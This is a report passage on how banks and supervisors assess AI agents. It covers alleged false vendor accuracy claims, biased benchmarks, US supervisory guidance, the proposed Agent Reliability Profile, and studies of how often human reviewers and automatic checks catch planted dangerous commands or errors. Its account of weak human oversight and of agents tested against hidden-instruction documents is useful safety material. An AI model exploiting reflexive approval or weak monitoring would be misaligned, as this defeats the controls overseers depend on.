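Pieces paid no fine under the settlement. It must disclose how it defines and calculates any such metric, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces can instead have an independent auditor assess its products, according to the law firm Goodwin (2024). The audit would be more useful to a hospital, because a clear definition does not show that Pieces calculated the metric correctly.

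### Nate's hidden workers

Nate's app supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In February 2020 an investor asked Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, how often a person had to get involved. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites the app's target customers used most. His answer excluded problems such as failed card payments and out-of-stock products.

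The SEC alleges that people, many of them contractors in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate raised more than $42 million in total.

The investor had tried the app, and the purchase had gone through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of investors whose orders they should complete promptly. A successful demonstration doesn't show whether software or a person completed the task.

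Records could have settled that question. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Nate tracked its automation rate on a dashboard and that Saniger restricted access to it. A bank testing an agent could ask for a log of every action taken on a sample of its own cases, including any by the vendor's staff. Human help doesn't necessarily make a service worse, but the bank has to know about it to judge the agent and its cost, and to know who has seen its customers' data.

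Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test*, a mid-2026 review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes his case as the first over AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of a settlement. The review also covers Kubient, an advertising technology company that claimed its AI had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, there was no data behind that figure. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

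### Actions in 2026 and the allegations against Delve

Two lawsuits from 2026 concern other kinds of claim. In May the SEC sued Nathan Fuller, a Texas man, alleging that he raised about $12.3 million from roughly 150 investors and told them he had built AI trading bots. InvestmentNews' *SEC sues Texas man over alleged $12.3 million AI crypto scheme* (2026) reports that the SEC disputes that the bots were real. This is an investment case, but it concerns alleged fraud rather than an unreliable agent. In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and related companies over what they had told users about the safety of the chatbot Grok (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). Grok is a consumer product, so that case is only a comparison.

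The allegations against Delve are more relevant to compliance work. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security certifications and SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company protects data. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS, 2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. In *Delve*, the whistleblower, who uses the name deepdelver, also alleges that the company hosted public pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place. The post links to what it describes as leaked reports.

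Delve has rejected the allegations, saying that independent auditors issue the final reports and that it only provides the software. How much that reply matters depends on whether the auditors did their own testing or simply signed what they received. These are allegations, not findings by a court or regulator. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has left the startup programme Y Combinator, but its departure doesn't establish whether any audit report was false.

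IANS warns that companies relying on flawed certifications may themselves be liable. A bank could reduce this risk by asking the auditor directly what it tested and when, and who chose and paid it. Even a sound SOC 2 report would not show whether an agent's answers are right, because it covers only the vendor's controls.

### Benchmarks that favour a product

A vendor can also support its claims with a benchmark. *Evaluating Financial Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Gulati, Singhania and colleagues, 2026) compared SuperInvesting, an AI product for investment research, with GPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity on questions about Indian companies. SuperInvesting came first in four of the benchmark's five parts and second in the other.

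The researchers' relationship to SuperInvesting is unclear. They all list The Future University as their affiliation and mention no connection with SuperInvesting, but they analysed 432 poorly rated answers from a live financial AI service, data that outsiders can seldom obtain. They describe the people who wrote the questions only as specialists with experience in equity research, and don't say who marked the answers or whether the markers knew which system had written them. The number of questions is "95+" in the abstract and 71 in the main text.

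Gulati and colleagues say that the questions, rubrics and raw answers are available as supplementary material, so others could mark the answers again. This would be worthwhile because some questions have no single correct answer. For one question, the five systems had to score the engineering company Larsen & Toubro out of 100, based on its order book, working capital and profit margin. The question included the weight of each measure but not how to convert the measures into points. The systems gave scores from 60 to 87.2, any of which could be defensible.

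The scoring of refusals also affects the ranking. A system that declined to answer generally scored zero for analysis but kept credit for not inventing anything. GPT invented the most figures, yet it ranked above Claude in the part on accuracy and hallucination because Claude often declined to answer. An investor who prefers no figure to a false one might rank Claude above GPT.

The consistency formula has a more basic fault. As printed, it is 1 minus the variance of the answers, so the score depends on the unit of measurement. If a system gives a company's profit as 100 billion rupees in one run and 102 billion in another, the variance is 1 and the score is 0. In trillions, the same answers are 0.100 and 0.102, and the score is almost exactly 1. Unless the researchers rescaled the answers first, scores for different questions are not comparable.

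A-Team Insight's *AI Agents Need Better Data, Not Bigger Models* reports a narrower test by Daloopa, which sells financial data. The company gave 500 questions to agents using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents were right about 90% of the time with a structured financial database, up to 71 percentage points more than with the public web alone, so the lowest accuracy with the web alone must have been around 20%.

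The seller's kind of product again did best, but the result is plausible because a labelled figure is easier to find in a database than on the web. The comparison is less useful to a bank that already pays for another database. A-Team Insight does not explain how Daloopa chose the questions, and if the database contained every answer, the test did not measure gaps in coverage. If the database covered 80% of a bank's questions, an agent that got 90% of those right and none of the others would be 72% accurate overall.

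Daloopa's most useful finding is that many of the errors that persisted with a good database came from naming conventions and from financial years that don't end in December. Galeone and colleagues saw a similar problem when their agent read the wrong year's accounts. Daloopa's agents also did worse on companies outside the United States. Daloopa sells data and could have blamed everything on poor web sources, but it still reported the errors that remained.

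The best argument for letting sellers publish benchmarks is that they often have specialist staff, cleaned data and records of real failures that a university would struggle to get. A bank can learn from their tests which errors to look for, even if the tests are a weak basis for choosing a product. To make its ranking credible, a seller could let outsiders write some of the questions, have experts mark the answers without knowing which system produced them, and give competitors the same data and chance to configure their agents.

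### What "99% accurate" leaves out

These cases show how much a buyer needs to know before an accuracy figure means anything.

| Missing detail | What a buyer should ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 99% of what: cases, documents or statements? | Pieces' rate could imply 54 severe errors or 2,700 |
| Case selection | Are the test cases like ours? | Workado relied on academic text, but its customers mostly submitted other writing |
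| Refused or escalated cases | How many did the agent not finish, and how did they count? | Refusals lowered Claude's rank in the SuperInvesting test |
| Human correction | Did anyone repair or complete the work before marking? | Nate allegedly used contractors for nearly every order |
| Model version | Which model and harness produced the result? | The SuperInvesting paper names "GPT" and "Claude" without versions |
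| Error severity | What were the errors, and who decided which were serious? | Pieces disputed that a common scale of severity exists |
| Date of the test | Has the product or the work changed since? | Daloopa's test used GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced |

Leaving out refused and escalated cases can change an accuracy figure more than any other truthful way of counting. Suppose a bank gives an agent 1,000 alerts. The agent passes 200 to staff and decides the other 800, getting 792 right. The vendor can advertise 99% accuracy on attempted cases, but the agent has correctly completed only 79.2% of all cases.

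That may still be a good result. A second agent that decides all 1,000 alerts and gets 950 right would complete more of the work, but it would make 50 unflagged errors, compared with the first agent's 8. If staff decide the 200 escalated alerts correctly, the first agent avoids 42 errors but requires 200 reviews, or about five reviews per error avoided. It is the better choice whenever avoiding an undetected error is worth more to the bank than the staff time for five reviews, which is likely if the error is a missed sanctions match.

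The bank also needs enough staff for the escalated alerts, which will probably be the slowest to review. If those 200 alerts used to take half of the team's time, the agent can save at most the other half, not 80%. Staff may also make more mistakes on them than on ordinary alerts, so the bank should measure the accuracy of the agent and staff together.

Passing a fifth of cases to staff is acceptable only if the agent passes on the right ones. All 8 of its errors could be suspicious alerts that it closed, and the 99% accuracy figure would not show this. The bank would still have to recheck a sample of closed alerts.

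## What US bank supervisors ask to see

A bank that relies on an AI agent may have to justify its use to supervisors. Alongside state agencies, three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). For years the federal agencies shared a guide, SR 11-7, to the quantitative models banks use. In April 2026 they replaced it with guidance that leaves out AI agents. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers agents, but the framework has no enforceable standards, so a bank can't look up how accurate an agent must be.

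### SR 11-7 and what carries over to agents

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. It became the basis of model risk management, the practices by which banks test, document and monitor their quantitative models, such as a formula that predicts how likely a borrower is to default. Validation had three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", or critical review by independent experts. The consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* notes that the 2026 guidance keeps the three parts of validation.

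All four ideas apply to an agent, but some are much harder to put into practice when a vendor supplies the model and can change it.

| Element | Default-prediction formula | Credit memo agent with a vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Review the formula, its assumptions and its data | Review the instructions, tools and permissions, but not the inside of the model |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare predicted defaults with actual ones | Have experts redo a sample of memos from the filings |
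| Ongoing monitoring | Watch for changes in borrowers or markets | Also retest whenever the vendor changes the model |
| Effective challenge | Independent experts can have the formula changed | Independent experts can restrict or stop the agent, but can't change the vendor's model |

Of the things supervisors ask to see, evidence of conceptual soundness is the hardest to provide for an AI agent. A bank can read a formula and ask why it gives so much weight to a borrower's debt, but it can't inspect a commercial language model in the same way. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests comparing conventional models with other models when they are hard to assess on theoretical grounds. Agreement between AI agents is weak evidence that they are sound, though, because they can make the same mistake, as seven did in MBABench-2.0.

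A bank can do outcomes analysis, but loan defaults happen too rarely and too late to be the outcome it tests. Suppose a bank makes 500 loans a year, 2% of which eventually default, and the vendor replaces the agent's model every three months. Each version would write the memos for about 125 loans, of which two or three would default, perhaps years later. If one version's mistakes raised the default rate to 3%, the bank would see about one extra default and could not distinguish it from chance. It would learn much more by having credit officers redo some of the memos right away.

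Monitoring matters more for an agent than for a formula, which stays the same until the bank changes it. But a small monthly sample can miss a bad update. Suppose 2% of memos contain a serious error, and the bank checks 50 memos a month and investigates if it finds three or more errors. If an update triples the error rate to 6%, the bank will still find fewer than three errors in the first month about 42% of the time. The bank would do better to keep a fixed set of marked loan files and rerun the agent on them before accepting any update. To do this, it needs the vendor to give notice of updates.

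Effective challenge carries over best to AI agents because it depends on people. According to the Federal Reserve, challengers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A second language model might help them find errors, but it has no standing to stop a deployment.

### Why the 2026 guidance leaves agents out

The agencies issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026, as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition leaves out simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. The agencies also excluded generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI.

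At the bank that lends to manufacturers, the guidance therefore covers the formula that predicts defaults, but not the agent that drafts the credit memo or the spreadsheet that calculates the ratios. A debt figure from the wrong year could lead to a bad loan, just as a faulty formula could.

In anti-money-laundering work, a statistical model that raises alerts can still fall under the new guidance, but an agent that closes them does not. This is so even though wrongly closed alerts are harder to find than wrongly raised ones. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model risk management applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

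The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding even for the models it covers. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's version adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools the guidance leaves out. Agents are therefore still subject to supervision, but each bank must work out for itself what evidence is enough.

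The agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC (2026) also presented the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks. The agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts part of this reasoning. It argues that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. The OCC was therefore right, in its view, to remove a framework that didn't fit, but removing it without a replacement is risky. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests, monitors and challenges its agents. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies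 for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule, despite being labelled guidance. Banks may therefore be wary of assuming that its successor is optional.

Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks, even though regulators may find it impractical to write definitive guidance while the technology is changing so fast. Harker (2026) is more optimistic and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to step in.

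Rapid change is a good reason not to write detailed rules about the technology, since a rule on how to configure a 2024 model would be useless by now. It is a weaker reason to avoid describing tests of results, because redoing a random sample of finished memos or rechecking closed alerts works the same way whichever model the agent uses.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, titled *Super Intelligence*. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The term doesn't imply unusual ability, and one of the OCC's examples is a simple agent that follows rules. The OCC prepared the document with help from AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

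The framework has sixteen components in six pillars, and two components appear in more than one pillar. The questions in the last column below are examples for a credit memo agent, not the OCC's wording.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can the agent only draft memos, or can it also change loan records? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What happens if a memo leaves out a past default? |
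| Control | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Who approves each memo, and which clients' files can the agent open? |
| Oversight | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting | Who is accountable, and who sees the error rate? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can the bank stop the agent and carry on lending? |
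| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, internal audit | How does the bank know that its controls still work? |

Under the first component, a bank may document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says a bank may document this before deployment and again after a material change. This fits Hsu and colleagues' argument that the deployment is the thing to assess.

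The main principle is that controls should be stricter where failure could do more harm. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft. Other factors include whether the bank can reverse the action, how sensitive the data is, and how much the agent can do without a person.

This is a sensible way to set priorities, because a benchmark score doesn't show what an agent has permission to do. But drafting is low-risk only if someone checks the draft. Sullivan & Cromwell's false citations were drafting errors that the firm's review missed. A bank that puts a drafting agent in a low-risk category should therefore have evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes.

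Closing one alert wrongly may do little harm, but an agent that closes thousands a month could let through a whole type of money laundering. A bank that assessed each decision separately would underestimate this risk.

### Human review under the framework

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves the agent's output before anyone uses it or the agent acts on it. A "human on the loop" watches the agent work and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

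If an agent handled 10,000 alerts a month and an analyst spent five minutes approving each decision, the bank would need about 833 hours of review a month, or five full-time analysts. Having someone watch the agent instead would be far cheaper, but that person could stop only the mistakes they noticed. An attempt to make a forbidden payment is easy to notice, but a wrongly closed alert is hard to notice because it looks like any other closed alert.

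A bank could combine the two by requiring approval for payments and other actions it can't undo, and letting the agent close low-risk alerts while analysts recheck a random sample. If the analysts find a mistake, the bank can reopen the alert, although the money may have moved by then.

### Testing, monitoring and vendors

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework lets the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing vary with the stakes. Some principles of model risk management may still be useful for agents, but a bank may adapt them to a system that gives different results on repeated runs or relies on a model that a vendor keeps updating. The bank could run the same cases several times and repeat the test after each update.

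Such testing takes a lot of expert time. If the bank keeps 300 marked loan files and an expert needs 109 minutes to review each new memo, the average review time in GDPval, one round would take 545 hours. Testing four updates a year would take 2,180 hours, more than one person's working year. The bank could use software to check figures and dates, and have experts review only questions of judgement. If it also used an LLM judge to save more time, it would have to recheck the judge after each update.

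The framework covers monitoring of both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring both is one of its most useful points for compliance work, because an agent can be accurate on average and still miss suspicious alerts.

The OCC places vendor risk, auditability and internal audit alongside testing in the assurance pillar, which covers evidence that controls continue to work. The April guidance sets out principles for vendors' conventional models that would also suit agents. The Federal Reserve recognises that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to understand the product's design and performance, validate it, and keep checking that it is accurate and fit for purpose. A vendor's accuracy figure would therefore not be enough on its own. Either the bank or an outside party can do the validation.

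The April guidance is flexible about who does the validation. The Federal Reserve considers the rigour of the review more important than which part of the organisation the reviewers work in. That may help a small bank with few specialists, but a team whose bonus depends on launching the agent has a reason to search less thoroughly for faults. The guidance does include conflicts of interest between development and validation teams among the issues that clear roles should address.

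Under the April guidance, internal auditors check whether the bank's validation practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, but generally don't repeat the validation. Internal audit found the untraceable logs in the consumer credit deployment that Guda and colleagues describe. A usable log for an agent would also record which version of the model made each decision, because otherwise the bank may be unable to reconstruct a decision after an update.

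The OCC says explicitly that the framework doesn't bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. Banks needn't treat AI as a separate category of risk or set a separate limit on how much of that risk they will accept. The framework may still influence banks in practice, because they typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's Reuters report, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). Banks also lack an agreed format for the evidence. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, has proposed to supply one.

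### What examiners asked about in 2026

In June, before the November framework, Quartz (2026) reported that examiners were already applying established rules on models, outside vendors and consumer protection to banks' AI. They looked especially at whether AI tools were using information without permission. Banks also had to show that they could disconnect from a vendor whose system had been compromised.

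To show supervisors that an agent didn't use one client's data in work for another, a bank would need a record of every file the agent opened, or permissions that block access to other clients' files. Checking the agent's work isn't enough, because a correct memo may still draw on another client's file.

Schroeder reports that US regulators have also asked banks how they use advanced models, what limits they set and how they monitor them. A bank could answer these questions about controls in detail without knowing how often its agent is wrong. Some banks may not know, since most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, in finance and other fields, had no benchmark of their own.

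Federal supervisors have also been trying to ask for less in some areas. In July, Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter approach to low-risk uses of AI. The OCC and FDIC have adopted standards that focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

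Those standards could spare banks some pointless paperwork. But with agents, documents are often the only way to find a problem before it causes a financial loss. A missed sanctions match, for example, may cost the bank nothing until an investigator finds it. If examiners give records less weight, they will have to rely more on measured results, such as the miss rate in a sample of closed alerts.

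### State examiners and the EU

On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, released its own AI framework. According to the Targeted News Service copy of the announcement, the framework helps state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial companies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework includes questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

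State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the playbook could reach many banks too small to be the main audience for the April guidance. Small banks are more likely to buy an agent than build one, and less likely to have staff who can test it. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling banks what to document about their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

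The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring performance figures. Providers of high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, must test them against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance and state their accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for lending, so a buyer would still need to ask how the provider arrived at its figure. An agent that writes memos about loans to manufacturers would probably fall outside the creditworthiness category, which covers individuals, not companies.

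## A proposed evidence file for each agent: the Agent Reliability Profile

MLCommons has proposed the Agent Reliability Profile, a file of evidence about one agent at one institution. Hsu and colleagues published the proposal in September 2026 as a working draft for comment. Michael Hsu, the first author, previously led the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency.

A bank claims that an agent is reliable under specific conditions, so that a test can disprove the claim. The bank states how much the agent does without a person, where it works, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it. The claim covers only those conditions.

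### One file for each deployment

A Profile covers a deployment because the bank's choices determine much of what an agent can do. The file must identify the model version, harness, tools, credentials, hosting, accountable owner and date. It can include a vendor's test results as supporting evidence, but they can't replace a test of the deployment.

MLCommons has a separate scheme for products, the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, which is a set of benchmarks that measure how reliably a product supports a particular task (MLCommons, 2025). A product could do well on these benchmarks and still be unsafe at a bank that gave it permission to close alerts it was only meant to summarise.

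Some banks let staff build agents on a shared platform, where agents appear and change too quickly for anyone to write each file by hand. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate Profile for the platform, which limits the autonomy, actions and data available to every agent built on it. Each agent's Profile refers to those limits. This saves a lot of work but concentrates the risk, because one agent that gets past the limits disproves the claim that the platform enforces them and voids the Profiles of all the others.

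### An alert-triage agent, from claim to test

Hsu and colleagues illustrate the Profile with an agent that investigates money-laundering alerts about retail customers, drafts an explanation and recommends what to do. It handles two patterns: rapid movement of funds, and structuring (splitting deposits to stay below the reporting limit, as the café may have done). The last column below applies the draft's general tests to this agent.

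| Part of the claim | What the bank states | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | An analyst approves each recommendation before the bank acts on it | Approval records show that analysts accept recommendations by reflex |
| Domain of use | Retail alerts about structuring and rapid movement of funds | The agent carries on working when it receives a sanctions-evasion alert |
| Actions | It may read, analyse, draft and recommend, but not close a case, file a report, freeze an account or contact a customer | Its login would allow it to close a case |
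| Controls | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, and a record that preserves the evidence | Its credentials allow it to change customer data |

Some of these tests only require checking the agent's settings. If the bank's policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credentials allow changes, a reviewer can find the conflict by comparing the two before the agent handles any alerts. Other tests require running the agent on ordinary cases, cases outside its domain, tool failures, outdated data and documents with hidden instructions. Hsu and colleagues recommend repeated runs and metrics like those in the Princeton study, but they keep the results separate instead of combining them into one score.

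The agent must also meet floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. In this example, it must not attempt a prohibited action or invent a fact in an explanation. It must recognise alerts outside its domain often enough to meet a set threshold, and the bank must verify how it handles customer data. An agent that invented one transaction in 300 explanations would fail, even if the other 299 were perfect.

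A rule that allows no invented facts is stricter when the test is longer. An agent that invents a fact in 1% of its explanations has a 61% chance of passing a test with 50 alerts (0.99^50), but only a 5% chance with 300. A bank that tested its agent on fewer alerts would therefore be more likely to pass. The draft requires a test plan that sets the number of runs but doesn't set a minimum, which a shared standard would need to do.

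The example also sets no limit on missed suspicious alerts, the failure that matters most in this work. An agent could recommend closing a fifth of all suspicious alerts and still pass if its explanations were truthful and it stayed within its permissions. The bank's tests should also measure whether the recommendations are correct, so the miss rate could appear in the results. But unless the bank sets its own limit, it could issue the Profile despite a high miss rate.

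Hsu and colleagues give no test results for this agent, so the example ends with the claim and its conditions.

### When the claim expires

The alert-triage claim expires after one month, or sooner if there is a material change. Changes that would normally void a Profile include using the agent for a new kind of work, allowing it more consequential actions, removing a critical control, or changing the model or harness in a way that could alter its behaviour. Smaller changes might need only a partial retest, but the draft doesn't define exactly which changes qualify.

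Hsu and colleagues describe how this could work for a payments agent. The vendor releases a new model version. Because this is on the agent's list of voiding changes, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the committee responsible for AI sees the suspension the same day. This works only if the vendor gives notice of its updates.

### Three levels of assurance

The contents of a Profile are the same at every level of assurance, but the evidence behind them differs.

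| Level | Who tests the agent | What the bank can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | Nobody; the bank compiles its own documents and settings | This is the agent we believe we are running |
| 2, Validated | The bank, in its own environment | Our tests found no critical control failure |
| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor, in the bank's environment | Someone else's tests found no critical control failure |

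The four parts of the claim can have different levels, and the overall level is the lowest of them:

overall level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

Suppose an independent assessor has tested the alert agent's permitted actions and controls, and the bank has tested the agent's domain but only asserted that analysts review its recommendations. The four levels are 3, 3, 2 and 1, and the overall level is the lowest of these, 1. The average, 2.25, would hide that nobody has tested the approvals.

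The levels rate the evidence about an agent, so a mediocre agent could be at Level 3 while an excellent one with less evidence is at Level 1. Hsu and colleagues see Level 1 mainly as a cheap way for a bank to list all its agents, and Level 3 as suitable for the riskier ones.

A separate flag marks agents that an independent assessor has also run in a shared test environment with hidden tasks. This makes agents at different banks comparable, but the flag doesn't raise an agent's overall level because the agent doesn't work in that environment. The shared environment could be especially useful to small banks that can't afford their own tests, but it is also the most expensive part to build. MLCommons acknowledges that covering a reasonable range of tasks with reliability benchmarks "would require immense effort".

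### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows

Independent, accredited auditors can already certify banks and vendors against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations should manage their AI systems. According to Hsu and colleagues, certification shows that an institution has a well-structured management system but does not show how any particular agent behaves.

Suppose two certified banks test their alert agents every quarter, record the results and assign someone to deal with problems. One bank's agent misses 2% of suspicious alerts and the other's 20%. Both banks could keep their certificates, because the auditors assess how each bank manages its agents rather than the agents' error rates. The certificate is still useful, since a bank with no process for acting on test results will get little benefit from a Profile.

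*Evaluate AI Agent Security*, a guide from Fin, which sells AI agents, contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with AIUC-1, a newer standard that requires technical tests of agents' behaviour every quarter. A vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate would have some evidence about its product, but not about a bank's deployment of it.

### Why reflexive approval changes the tier

Hsu and colleagues define five tiers of autonomy by what the agent does and who takes over when it can't continue.

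| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the work | Nobody needs to |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts each time | The person |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, at any point |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when something triggers a warning | The person, after a handoff |
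| T4 | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a safe state |

The alert-triage agent is meant to be at T2. But if the analysts click "approve" on everything, the agent is in effect deciding which alerts to close, and Hsu and colleagues would place it at T3, whatever its settings. The bank would then have to show that the agent asks for help at the right times and that analysts can take over quickly and competently. The bank might also find that the agent has had more autonomy than its policy allows.

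A higher tier is not always more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that depends on an inattentive person.

To find out whether reviewers really check what they approve, the draft proposes recording how long they take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them exactly what the action will affect. This information is easy to collect, but quick approvals and few rejections could mean either that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is good.

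Hsu and colleagues therefore also propose testing reviewers directly. The bank occasionally inserts a harmless but materially wrong proposal, records whether the reviewer notices, and blocks the action before it has any effect. For the alert agent, the proposal could be to close a case that an investigator has already found suspicious. Because the bank knows the right answer, it can measure how many of these errors reviewers catch.

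### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Anthropic ran a similar test on people using its programming agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and were asked to approve the agent's commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests.

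An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures when it made that check the default, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in this test, which matters since a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had no systems of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a bank's analysts would be.

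The drop over a session has fewer alternative explanations, because it compares testers under the same conditions. Anthropic's usage data also suggests that people review an agent's plans more closely than its commands. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of plans. A bank might therefore get better reviews by asking analysts to make fewer, more important decisions.

Managers who check documents at work also miss many errors. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 813 human resources and finance managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the drafts, some that an "AI employee" had, and some that a human employee had. In the AI tool group, the managers' average F1 score for finding the errors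 was 0.48 out of 1.

On average, the label made no detectable difference to how well managers checked the work, even when they thought a person had done it. But 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked for employers that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. In that subgroup, the "AI employee" label lowered F1 by about 7 points from 0.44. Those managers also took less responsibility for the documents and were more likely to ask for another review. The subgroup result comes from a preliminary draft and needs to be replicated, but a bank could easily avoid the risk by naming a person as the owner of each agent's work.

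*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could spot errors planted in some AI ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

At those rates, reviewers could reject a plausible share of recommendations and still miss most of the errors. Suppose an alert agent makes 10,000 recommendations and 200 are wrong. Reviewers would reject 88 of the wrong ones and 980 of the right ones. The rejection rate of nearly 11% would suggest that they were checking the agent's work, but 112 of the 200 errors would get through, and a bank would need the planted errors to discover this.

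A wrong suggestion can also make an expert's own judgement worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists first saw ten cases with correct suggestions, to build trust, and then 40 test cases, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

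The experts in *EduPanel*, by contrast, rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's. This suggests that forming a judgement before seeing the agent's may help. A bank could have analysts decide a random sample of alerts before they see the agent's recommendations. Their decisions would also give the bank an independent check on the agent.

Human review can work well when reviewers have the expertise and information they need. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. They usually identified these errors, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they didn't notice.

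These studies differ too much to give a typical catch rate for bank staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. An alert that takes five minutes to verify from one screen may therefore get a much better review than a credit memo whose figures come from six filings.

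The evidence supports Hsu and colleagues' decision to treat human approval as a claim that needs testing. It also shows why a bank can't rely on a catch rate from another study.

### Designing a test of reviewers

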